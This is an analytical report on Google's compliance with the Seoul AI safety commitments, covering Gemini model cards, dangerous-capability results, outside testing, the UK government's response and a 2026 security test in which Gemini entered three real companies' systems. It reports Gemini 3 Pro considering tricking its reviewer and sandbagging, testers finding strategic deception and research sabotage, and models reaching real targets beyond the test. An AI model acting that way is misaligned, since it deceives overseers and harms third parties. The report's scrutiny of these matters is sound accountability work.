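### Paragraph I: assessing risks before release

In its background document, PauseAI accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I because Google published its first safety report almost a month after release and did not mention external testing in it.

Neither reason is convincing alone. Paragraph I covers assessing risks, not publishing the results, so a company could test a model thoroughly, publish nothing and still comply. PauseAI also quotes the duty to consider results from "[…] external evaluations as appropriate", omitting the words "internal and", which helps its case. Under the full sentence, developers should consider both internal and external evaluations, with discretion over both.

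PauseAI's document leaves a better argument unstated. The late report may be evidence that the testing itself was late or incomplete, as Kevin Bankston had suspected in April, and that Google relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0 when it released the model. The qualifier "as appropriate" does not help Google here, because it applies to assessments before and during training and to the choice of evaluations, but not to the basic duty to assess risks "before deploying that model or system". The words "that model" suggest that assessing its predecessor is not enough.

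PauseAI could also have cited paragraph II, in which developers promise to monitor how close a model is to their danger thresholds. Google found that the March version had crossed its alert threshold for cyberattacks. If Google learned this only after 25 March, it released the model without knowing how close the model was to a dangerous level. If it knew beforehand, it did the promised monitoring but kept the most important result from the public for 34 days.

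Google has a reasonable defence. It said in the first model card that it ran its dangerous-capability evaluations before release, and nobody has shown this to be false. Even if Google relied partly on Gemini 2.0, an estimate based on a closely related model is still a kind of risk assessment, and the Seoul text does not prescribe a method.

Google also had discretion over outside testing, but this part of the defence is weaker. Outside groups had tested Gemini 2.0 Pro and later tested the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google evidently thought such tests appropriate for models of this kind. It would have to argue that they were appropriate in May but not in March, which it can do only by treating the March release as something less than deployment.

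UK AISI's late access is weaker evidence of a breach of paragraph I than the coverage implies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google signed the commitments at Seoul, and its home government, in the sense used in the UK government text, is the American one. On a strict reading, it matters more whether the US AI Safety Institute tested the model. Fortune also asked about that institute and got no answer, and TIME's account of the testers does not mention it.

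The public evidence does not prove that Google broke the letter of paragraph I, and only dated internal records could settle the question. The case that Google broke the paragraph's spirit is much stronger. Developers assess a model before deployment so that the results can affect the decision to release it. As far as anyone outside Google knows, no result from an external assessment could have affected the decision of 25 March.

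### Paragraph VII: public transparency

The letter's signatories quote Google's promise of "public transparency" about its testing, which comes from paragraph VII. PauseAI does not argue this point in its background document. TIME and Nolan rely on a related phrase in the preamble, where the companies affirm that they will "publicly report" their models' abilities and limits.

Critics argue that such a promise means little unless the company publishes its report when people start using the model. People who defended the letter online compared Google's commitment to an ordinary promise, saying it is poor form to make a promise that everyone will naturally understand one way and later rely on the literal wording. By this reasoning, Google could have avoided misleading anyone by saying at Seoul that it would report within two months of release.

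Opponents of this view reply that Google promised to report, but not necessarily at launch. The Seoul text supports them. Paragraph I specifies a time, "before deploying", but paragraph VII doesn't, which suggests the drafters left it out deliberately. By the end of June Google had also published a good deal about how it tested the model, so it would be hard to argue that it had provided no public transparency.

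Google might also have cited the exception for sensitive commercial information, though it did not do so in either statement to the press. The exception could plausibly cover the exact scores at which Google considers a model dangerous, because an attacker or a competitor might use them. It is a poor fit for the names of the testers, which Google gave to a magazine after 60 politicians complained.

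Google therefore probably complied with the wording of paragraph VII. But it fell short of the spirit for at least the first 22 days, when the public had no safety document, and arguably until 28 April, when it published the dangerous-capability results.

### Paragraph VIII: explaining the role of outsiders

PauseAI's most serious charge is that Google "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII, in which developers promise to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. PauseAI says Google did not state whether governments were involved, even after reporters asked. Nolan and Kahn had made the same point more cautiously in April, calling Google "potentially in violation".

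A company can keep this promise with one sentence, but it does have to make a statement, and Google made none about governments for five months. A reader could not have told from the two model cards or the technical report whether any government had tested the model.

Google's defenders can point out that the paragraph does not require a company to name its testers, meet a deadline or answer journalists, and that the technical report did explain how private groups took part. Google might also say that a general description of its practice is enough. In its April 2025 report to the OECD, it wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" where it needs relevant expertise to judge how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. But that sentence describes only what Google might do, and it does not mention governments.

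Confidentiality is a more interesting defence, because the British government treats UK AISI's access to models as sensitive. Google may have thought it was not free to discuss the institute's work. But unlike paragraph VII, paragraph VIII has no exception for sensitive information. In August, Google also disclosed the institute's involvement without revealing any test results.

The hardest point for PauseAI to answer is that paragraph VIII sets no deadline. If a company can explain itself at any time, it can never break the paragraph, which seems an unreasonable way to read a promise of accountability. On a more natural reading, Google owed some explanation of the role of governments within a reasonable time after release, and certainly once reporters had asked. Google probably did break the letter of paragraph VIII between April and August 2025, though "explicitly" is too strong a word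 for such a loosely worded text. The statement to TIME mostly remedied the breach but left open whether the American government had tested the model.

### Why the campaigners chose Google

Some people who want developers to publish more about safety still disliked the letter. In an online discussion, one critic of the letter argued that Google was at worst the third-best developer at publishing evaluation results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse.

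Coverage of the letter gives this objection some support. TIME pointed out that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, a model from July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first card. Nolan added that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so a campaign concerned only with compliance would have written to them too.

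Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his organisation was also worried about other apparent violations and had focused on Google because it was nearby. Defenders of the letter argued online that the focus made sense because British politicians were signing it and Google DeepMind was the only leading developer with its headquarters in the UK. They also said that Meta and xAI already had a bad reputation for safety, whereas Google DeepMind had a fairly good one and few people knew about its lapse. One commenter added that Google's conduct mattered more because it was technically ahead of Meta and xAI.

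These are sensible reasons for choosing a target, but they do not show that Google behaved worse than its rivals. Targeting companies that have a good reputation to lose also means that companies without one get less attention for publishing less. But a letter to Google had a better chance of changing something, because Google claimed to be keeping its promises and could be embarrassed by evidence that it was not.

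The critic also worried that requiring reports on launch day could lead companies to rush their evaluations and force safety staff to work on the wrong things, and preferred a deadline of a month after release. The letter allows for such a deadline, since it asks only for a fixed timeline. One of the letter's defenders replied that the delay mattered mainly because it suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release, which it had promised to do.

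The critic at first doubted that Google had broken any commitment. After others pointed to the background document and UK AISI's late access, the critic conceded that "on balance" Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5, and added that perhaps these particular commitments did not matter much.

The remaining disagreement was about the value of the pledges. PauseAI accepted on its protest page that current models are not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that companies that ignore their promises while the stakes are low will be harder to hold to them later. This is plausible, although it assumes that voluntary pledges can restrain a company when the stakes are high. Miller himself seemed to doubt that, telling TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and calling for "real regulation".

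### The government's response

The British government had a chance to judge Google's conduct before the letter appeared. On 24 June 2025 a parliamentarian asked in a written question whether the technology secretary would discuss with Google its compliance with the Seoul commitments. The exchange appears in *Google* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In another question on 2 July, he was asked what assessment he had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

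The minister Feryal Clark gave the same answer to both questions, according to Parallel Parliament. She said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that UK AISI had ongoing discussions with all major developers, including Google DeepMind. She also welcomed Google's "recently published framework" and its plans to publish safety cases. She did not say whether Google had complied, and did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro even in reply to the question that named it.

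Ministers had plans for binding rules at the time. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, according to TIME, the press was reporting that the government had delayed its plans in order to align more closely with the Trump administration. In July, when a parliamentarian asked about mandatory testing before deployment, Clark replied that the government would bring forward AI legislation, but she gave no date in that part of her answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

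Google's statements to TIME and Fortune remain its only known replies to the letter. Its next public step with the government was a partnership agreement, signed by Hassabis and the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs UK AISI, published it on 11 December 2025. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google DeepMind agrees to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The agreement runs for three years and is not legally binding. It does not require that access come before a model's release or that either side tell the public about the access.

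Most of the agreement concerns other matters, such as scientific research and a possible "Gemini for Government" service for British departments. The department that answers questions in Parliament about Google's promises is therefore also Google's partner and a potential customer. The agreement includes a clause meant to keep future purchasing decisions fair, but there is no similar safeguard for the department's judgement of Google's safety commitments. UK AISI signed a separate research agreement with the company on the same day. Its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes two years of productive collaboration, including on model testing, and sets out plans for joint research on ways to monitor the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer.

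In January 2026 a lawmaker stated in another written question that Google had given UK AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before deployment, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that UK AISI aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Unless it does, the public has to rely on the developer to disclose whether and when the British government tested a model.

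## What Google published with each model from August 2025 to September 2026

By the time PauseAI published the lawmakers' letter on 29 August 2025, Google had already released another advanced model, this time publishing the safety document on the day of release. As far as the dates can be checked, it did the same for each of its main releases over the following year. The content of the documents improved unevenly. Google disclosed the most about dangerous capabilities with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and much less with the models that followed, and by September 2026 it was covering a new model's severe risks in four sentences.

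### Dates and documents

| Model | First public access | Model card | Lag in days | Separate FSF report | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, paying subscribers | 1 August 2025 | 0 | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, preview | 18 November 2025 | 0 | Yes, November 2025 | Four, in the launch post only |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | Probably 0 | No | No |
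| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, preview | 19 February 2026 | 0 | No | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 | No | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 | None cited in the card | One, in the launch post, for a single kind of test |

Most of the card dates come from Google DeepMind's index, which gives only the latest update. That is usually enough, because a card last updated on launch day must have existed by then. Other evidence supports several dates. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted from the Deep Think card on 1 August. Someone saved an early copy of the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which Google had put online and then withdrawn a few hours before the release. TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* gives 19 February as the release date on Google's cloud service. The launch date of Gemini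 3 Flash is the least certain.

According to *Model Drop*, a newsletter issue on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google released that model without a safety card and did not commit to a date for one. But Digital Applied (2026) dates the launch to 19 May, and Google's index gives the same date for the card. The newsletter's writer may have looked before the card went up. The writer also criticised Google for not disclosing classifications under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy, so the newsletter is weak evidence that the card was late.

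The index is less reliable on later changes. Between July and August 2026, Google added a sentence on strengthened safeguards to the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, but the index still lists 21 July as the latest update. Undated revisions like this make it harder to establish what the public knew and when.

Google also stopped using release labels to explain missing documents. It launched both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as previews, and its developer page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, still listed 3.1 Pro as a preview in August 2026. Under the reasoning Google had used in April 2025, it could have held back that model's card for six months. Google was now roughly meeting the lawmakers' first demand, to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, although it never said it had accepted their definition.

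### Deep Think and the threshold for weapons

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once before answering. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) announced it for subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid plan. Trusted testers had used it earlier, so the zero-day lag is measured from the first release to customers.

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in full because it differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5. More than half of Google DeepMind's 20-page *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) concerns the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The main finding was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the relevant Critical Capability Level (CCL) if it can significantly help a person with few resources to follow scientific procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially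 increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google concluded that Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for this CCL and that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself.

The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold. Google said the model had reached it and left only the more serious finding open.

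Google based its conclusion mainly on expert judgement. Eight Google experts and seven outside experts worked through specific attack scenarios with the model. Google then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time it would save. They thought the model helped substantially more than web search with some stages of an attack. Google did not publish their estimates, and it withheld the scenarios to prevent misuse. Withholding the scenarios is easy to defend, but average estimates would have been of little use to an attacker and would have helped readers judge how serious the finding was.

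Because it could not rule out the CCL, Google treated the model as if it might be dangerous and launched it with extra safeguards:

- Google trained the model to withhold dangerous help, added further controls around it and limited how many requests a user could make.
- An automated system reviewed past conversations for signs of misuse and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers, including weapons specialists.
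- Google could restrict or disable the accounts of people who seriously misused the model.
- Teams of testers kept trying to defeat the safeguards, for example with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

Google reasoned that building such a weapon takes a long time and many conversations, so monitoring would give it many chances to notice an attempt. The company also wrote a safety case arguing that the safeguards dealt with the risk, and its internal governance council reviewed this before launch. Google kept the safety case private, although only weeks earlier a British minister had welcomed its plans to publish such documents. It also gave no figures for how often testers had got past the safeguards, so readers could not tell how well the safeguards worked.

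Google launched Deep Think before outside testing was complete. It described the outside results on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as interim, and tests of whether the model might deceive its overseers were still under way. It did not name the outside testers.

Even so, the card was a clear improvement on Google's conduct that spring. Starting in March, the public had used a model for 34 days without knowing it had crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. In August, subscribers could read about a more worrying result on the day they got access. Google published this card four weeks before the lawmakers' letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it.

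In a November 2025 follow-up, Google wrote that its "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met" by Deep Think, but it did not describe the analysis. The index records no update to the original card, so a person who reads only that card will still read that Google needs to do more work before it can reach a conclusion.

### The Gemini 3 Pro safety report

Gemini 3 Pro was the first model after Gemini 2.5 for which Google published a separate report on severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has 25 numbered pages, while the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers the same subject in one page. Google concluded that the model had not reached any CCL. The table shows Google's main results beside those of the outside testers.

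| Area | Google's main result | Outside testers' finding |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Accurate answers, but too little new or detailed information; below the alert threshold | On chemical and biological weapons, saves time for trained users but helps others little; on radiological and nuclear weapons, "moderate" potential for misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 more realistic ones; above the alert threshold | Faster than people at some tasks, but weaker on hard ones |
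| Harmful manipulation | Changed people's views more than written arguments did, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro; below the alert threshold | Few overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts on extremism and harm to democracy |
| Machine learning research | Better than Gemini 2.5 on some tasks; below the alert threshold | Better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, but not reliably |
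| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting by stealth | A "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances |

Google added manipulation to its tests under the FSF. The company recruited 610 people through an online platform and measured their opinions before and after they discussed a topic with the model or read flashcards of common arguments. It also checked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google found no evidence that this made the newer model more effective.

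Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, which Google disclosed and decided to count. Because the old challenges had become almost useless for showing that a model was safe, Google relied on a new set that simulates entire attacks, each with several stages to complete in turn. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. This is good evidence that it could not carry out a full attack alone, but the CCL concerns how much a model helps a human attacker, and a person might complete the stages at which the model failed. Google called these results preliminary and hoped to report more details later.

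On CBRN weapons, Google reached a more reassuring conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro than it had about Deep Think three months earlier, even though the newer model improved on earlier models in one set of biology tests and showed no significant change in another, on virology. Between the two releases, Google had revised the FSF, and the CCL now depended on whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google said the new version was better calibrated to real-world harm, which may well be right, because knowing a laboratory procedure is different from being able to carry it out. But Google published neither alert threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change in its conclusion came from the model and how much from the new definition. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

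Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, also ran a trial that could have helped to settle the point. It randomly assigned novices to do laboratory work with the help of AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Google counted the preliminary results as part of its evidence but did not report them.

The report is most open about the model's behavior during tests. An appendix quotes passages in which Gemini 3 Pro recognized that it was in an artificial environment, wondered whether its reviewer was another AI that it could trick, and considered performing badly on purpose. Google found no case in which the model did so. Google had little to gain commercially from publishing these passages, and they let other researchers judge whether the model's test scores can be trusted.

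Google wrote that outside testers chose their own methods and that their findings informed its decision on the CCLs. The testers evaluated an earlier version of the model that Google considered similar to the final one, as did Google's own staff in some areas. Google refers to the outside testers in the report only as "third party evaluator(s)".

Google named outside testers in its launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, by Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu. Google said it had given "early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and had obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. It therefore disclosed UK AISI's involvement on launch day. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, UK AISI had received the model only after the public did, and Google took 157 days to disclose the institute's involvement.

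This met much of the lawmakers' third demand, that Google state for each release who had tested the model and when. But Google did not say how early UK AISI got access, which version it tested or what it found, and the safety report does not mention the institute. The report also does not link its findings to individual companies, so it is unclear which of the three observed the deceptive behavior.

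As a further precaution, Google gave safety testers access to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode first and told subscribers they would have to wait some weeks. In the model card, Google wrote only that safety tests in this mode had "yielded results consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment".

### Less detail on Gemini 3.1 Pro

In February 2026 Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran another full evaluation, but this time it published no separate report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is nine pages long and gives the results in a summary table, with a short paragraph for each area. It does not mention outside testers. For more detail on the evaluations, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, written three months before the new model came out.

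Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on his blog, wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the tests, "but we don't get details", only a quick summary. He overstated the case in places. He thought the model had reached several alert thresholds, but Google reported only the one for cyberattacks. Google also gave some specific results on machine learning research. The model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, where a good human solution scores 1, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

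Google had said in June 2025 that it set its alert threshold for machine learning research above human performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the human reference by 27% on average but still scored below the threshold, and Google did not say in the card by how much. In the misalignment tests, the model succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, but Google considered it too inconsistent on the others to cross the misalignment threshold.

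Mowshowitz's complaint was strongest on cyberattacks, the one area in which Gemini 3 Pro had crossed an alert threshold. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than its predecessor but gave no scores. In November, Google had hoped to report more on its new set of simulated attacks, but in the February card it did not disclose whether the model had completed any of them.

Google also restored an assumption it had softened the previous summer. It wrote that if a model stays below an alert threshold, "we can assume" that its successors will stay below the CCL until the next round of tests. Google did not explain the change.

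The missing report is also relevant to Google's April 2025 promise to publish regular reports on dangerous capabilities. On 29 July 2026, Google DeepMind wrote on its frontier safety page that the full results of its evaluations were available in the reports listed below. The list contained one report, on Gemini 3 Pro.

### Flash cards that rely on another model's tests

Google's Flash models are faster and cheaper than its Pro models, and Google usually judged their severe risks from tests it had run on another model. In the first case, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro. Google had already tested Gemini 3 Pro in full, and those results set an upper limit on the risks from Gemini 3 Flash, so repeating every test would have added little.

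The argument became weaker as the Flash models improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google called its most generally capable model. Google acknowledged that Gemini 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" (agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), but found no material increase in the capabilities that matter for frontier safety. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) made the same argument for the next model.

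The performance table in the Gemini 3.6 Flash card makes Google's judgement that capabilities have not risen materially hard to accept without further evidence. On a benchmark of long software projects, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 37% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 49%. On a benchmark of machine learning engineering, which is close to one of the areas in the FSF, they scored 42.6%, 49.7% and 63.9%. A higher score on the second benchmark does not show that a model can automate AI research, and Google may have internal results that support its conclusion. But Google published the judgement without the figures behind it, even though under the FSF that judgement can determine whether Google runs the tests at all.

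Google ran additional cyber tests on both models because earlier ones had crossed the alert threshold. It reported that both models remained below the CCL, but again gave no scores. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it also strengthened the safeguards against jailbreaks on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, so thinner documentation did not necessarily mean weaker protection.

In August 2026 Google tested Gemini 3.7 Flash directly under version 3.1 of the FSF and found that the model had reached no CCL and none of the lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). Three weeks later Google relied on that result for the next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) covers frontier safety in the four sentences mentioned earlier. Google wrote that the new model had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the areas the FSF covers.

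Google described the same model rather differently to customers. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* promises "substantial gains" over Gemini 3.7 Flash and attributes them partly to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". The two statements can both be true if the training mainly improved the model's coding, or its ability to find and repair flaws, and did little to help with attacks. Google also said in the post that it had put repairing flaws ahead of exploiting them. But finding a flaw is also an early step in many attacks, so readers needed the cyber scores here. The post names one outside tester, Gray Swan, which measured how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

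Some of the cards now consist mostly of references to other cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* repeatedly refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. For more on the known limitations of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reader has to go to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, then to the cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash, and finally to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which has three sentences on the subject. They cover hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), slow responses and the date when the model's knowledge ends.

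### Models without a card

Google's index still has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, the experimental model from early 2025, and it does not give that explanation for any other model. But outsiders have used several versions of Gemini that do not appear in the index. One was a slower, more powerful version of Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder, Google made it available to a select group of mathematicians and researchers in August 2025. The Deep Think card gives results for the public version, which reached bronze standard.

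More importantly, the index omits two models that Google built for cybersecurity, although it has entries for music generators and robot controllers. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on 21 July 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on 2 September. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that, with its safeguards removed, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber did far better than the ordinary Gemini 3.5 and 3.6 Flash at finding serious flaws in complex software such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. Google said Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber was better still.

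Restricted access is a partial justification. Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only to "trusted defenders" such as government authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of widely used software. Google might also cite the FSF's exemption for small groups of trusted testers. But this program accepts applications and serves organisations that use the model for real work, and Google gave the model looser cyber safeguards than the public version. In the launch post, Google published scores for finding and repairing flaws but did not say whether the model had reached the cyber CCL.

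## Gemini's intrusions during an outside security test, and when Google disclosed them

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test run by an outside firm. Google learned of the intrusions in late July but said nothing publicly about them until 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. In the meantime, Google published model cards for two new models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

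### What happened in the test

The outside firm was Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv that tests models for AI developers before release. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* for Axios, describes the test as a "capture the flag" exercise. Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company inside a simulated environment, but the company had the same name as a real one. Irregular told the Journal that Gemini should not have been able to get online, but a source told Sabin that such tests normally had internet access and that Irregular and the developers had never fully agreed on the safeguards.

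Gemini entered the systems of the real company with that name and, in later runs, those of two other companies, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Outsiders cannot verify this, because Google gave its account in a statement to reporters and declined to identify the companies or the version of Gemini.

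Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also entered real systems during Irregular's tests, and Irregular attributes all four cases to the same fault. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the story is therefore much more about managing a supplier than about four developers losing control of their models. This is probably right about the main cause, but the models' behavior also mattered. In its 14 August post *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular wrote that it had given the models the correct addresses inside the simulation and that they stayed there in the vast majority of runs. In a handful of cases, they targeted the real company without being instructed to.

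### What Google knew and whom it told

On 21 July OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular then reviewed its own tests for similar cases and says it notified all the affected developers in late July, so Google had not known about the intrusions for about two months. Irregular says it missed them because such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. That seems a fair excuse for the delay before July, although it suggests that neither Irregular nor Google was watching the tests closely enough.

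After hearing from Irregular, Google investigated, informed the three organisations and notified federal authorities, according to Mediafax's *Modelul IA Gemini de la Google a spart trei sisteme externe*, which relays a report by NBC. It is unclear when Google took these steps. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said only that "we ensured the three entities were made aware". This could mean that Irregular contacted them, though Sabin reports that Adkins's team did. As of mid-August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

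The public had good reason to think that every affected developer had come forward, because Irregular wrote in its August post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google was one of those customers and had not commented. Later in the post, Irregular wrote more narrowly that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. It also wrote that a model had strayed to a different organisation's site in one instance, but Gemini alone seems to have done this twice. Irregular either left Google's case out of its count or described the incidents inaccurately.

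*Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined, a week before the post, to say whether its tests had affected more developers. The post gave no total either. Irregular argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Google did not write the post, but it could have corrected the impression the post left, and for five weeks it did not.

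### Google's reasons for staying silent

After the story came out, Google said it had seen no need for a public statement because the model had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. Google told the Journal that the incident was a case of "mistaken identity", not misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), a blog post based on coverage in The Verge, quotes Adkins as saying that "the model acted appropriately". Rediff adds that Google compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find and report flaws in its systems.

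The claim of mistaken identity is partly persuasive, because Irregular had told the model to attack a company and it picked the wrong one. If it then stopped on its own, it behaved better than some of the other models, at least one of which reached a production database. But a model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may do real damage while acting as if nothing were at stake. Google had considered a related problem important enough to report in November 2025, when it published passages in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was being tested. The May intrusions were evidence that a model could also mistake a real target for a test, and they had consequences outside the laboratory.

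Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing the incident too late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly, according to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*. Her second criticism is hard to assess without the test logs, which is a reason for Google to publish more.

The comparison with a bug bounty is weak. Companies that run bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, whereas these three had not agreed to any testing. The comparison might justify keeping their names private, since publicity could attract real attackers, but Google could have announced the incident without naming them.

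In early August, UK AISI published a technical report on similar unsanctioned activity by models it was evaluating, even though its investigation had found no harm. According to The Record, the institute named the models, gave the number and nature of the incidents and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review. Google could have published something similar in August, even if it held back details that might identify the companies.

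An announcement from Google would have shown that its models were affected too, and that any reassurance people had drawn from the company's silence was mistaken. But as the fourth such announcement, it would have added little about the cause, which was a better argument for staying silent, though Google does not seem to have made it. By mid-August the public knew about the fault in Irregular's tests, and three other developers had described their own cases. Irregular also reported that several models had attacked the same real site, so one of the three companies in Google's case may already have featured in another developer's disclosure.

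### How Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases

Anthropic began checking its past tests after OpenAI's announcement. It suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July, started notifying affected organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July, before any press report. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, according to PBS, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it made the announcement, which kept all three anonymous.

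Meta followed with a statement on 5 August. It acknowledged that one of its models had breached a third party during an Irregular test but said the incident involved neither an escape from a test environment nor a sophisticated cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). It is unclear whether Meta volunteered the statement or was responding to reporters. Meta played down the incident, as Google did, but did so more than six weeks before Google.

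| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | April to July 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Developer learned of them | By 27 July | Late July | Late July |
| First public account | 30 July | 5 August | 18 September |
| Who spoke first | Anthropic | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal |
| Time since the earliest intrusion | 13 to 17 weeks | 9 to 14 weeks | 16 to 20 weeks |
| Time since the developer learned | About a week | One to two weeks | Seven to eight weeks |

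The dates of the intrusions are the least certain part of the table. Constantin places them all in May, but the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident database, places those by Anthropic's models between April and July.

Google was not much slower than Anthropic if the delay is counted from the intrusions themselves, since Anthropic's earliest case also went unnoticed for months. The main difference is that Anthropic informed the public within about a week of finding out, while Google probably would not have done so at all without the Journal's inquiries. Google confirmed the newspaper's report rather than announcing the intrusions itself, although some headlines credited it with "disclosing" them.

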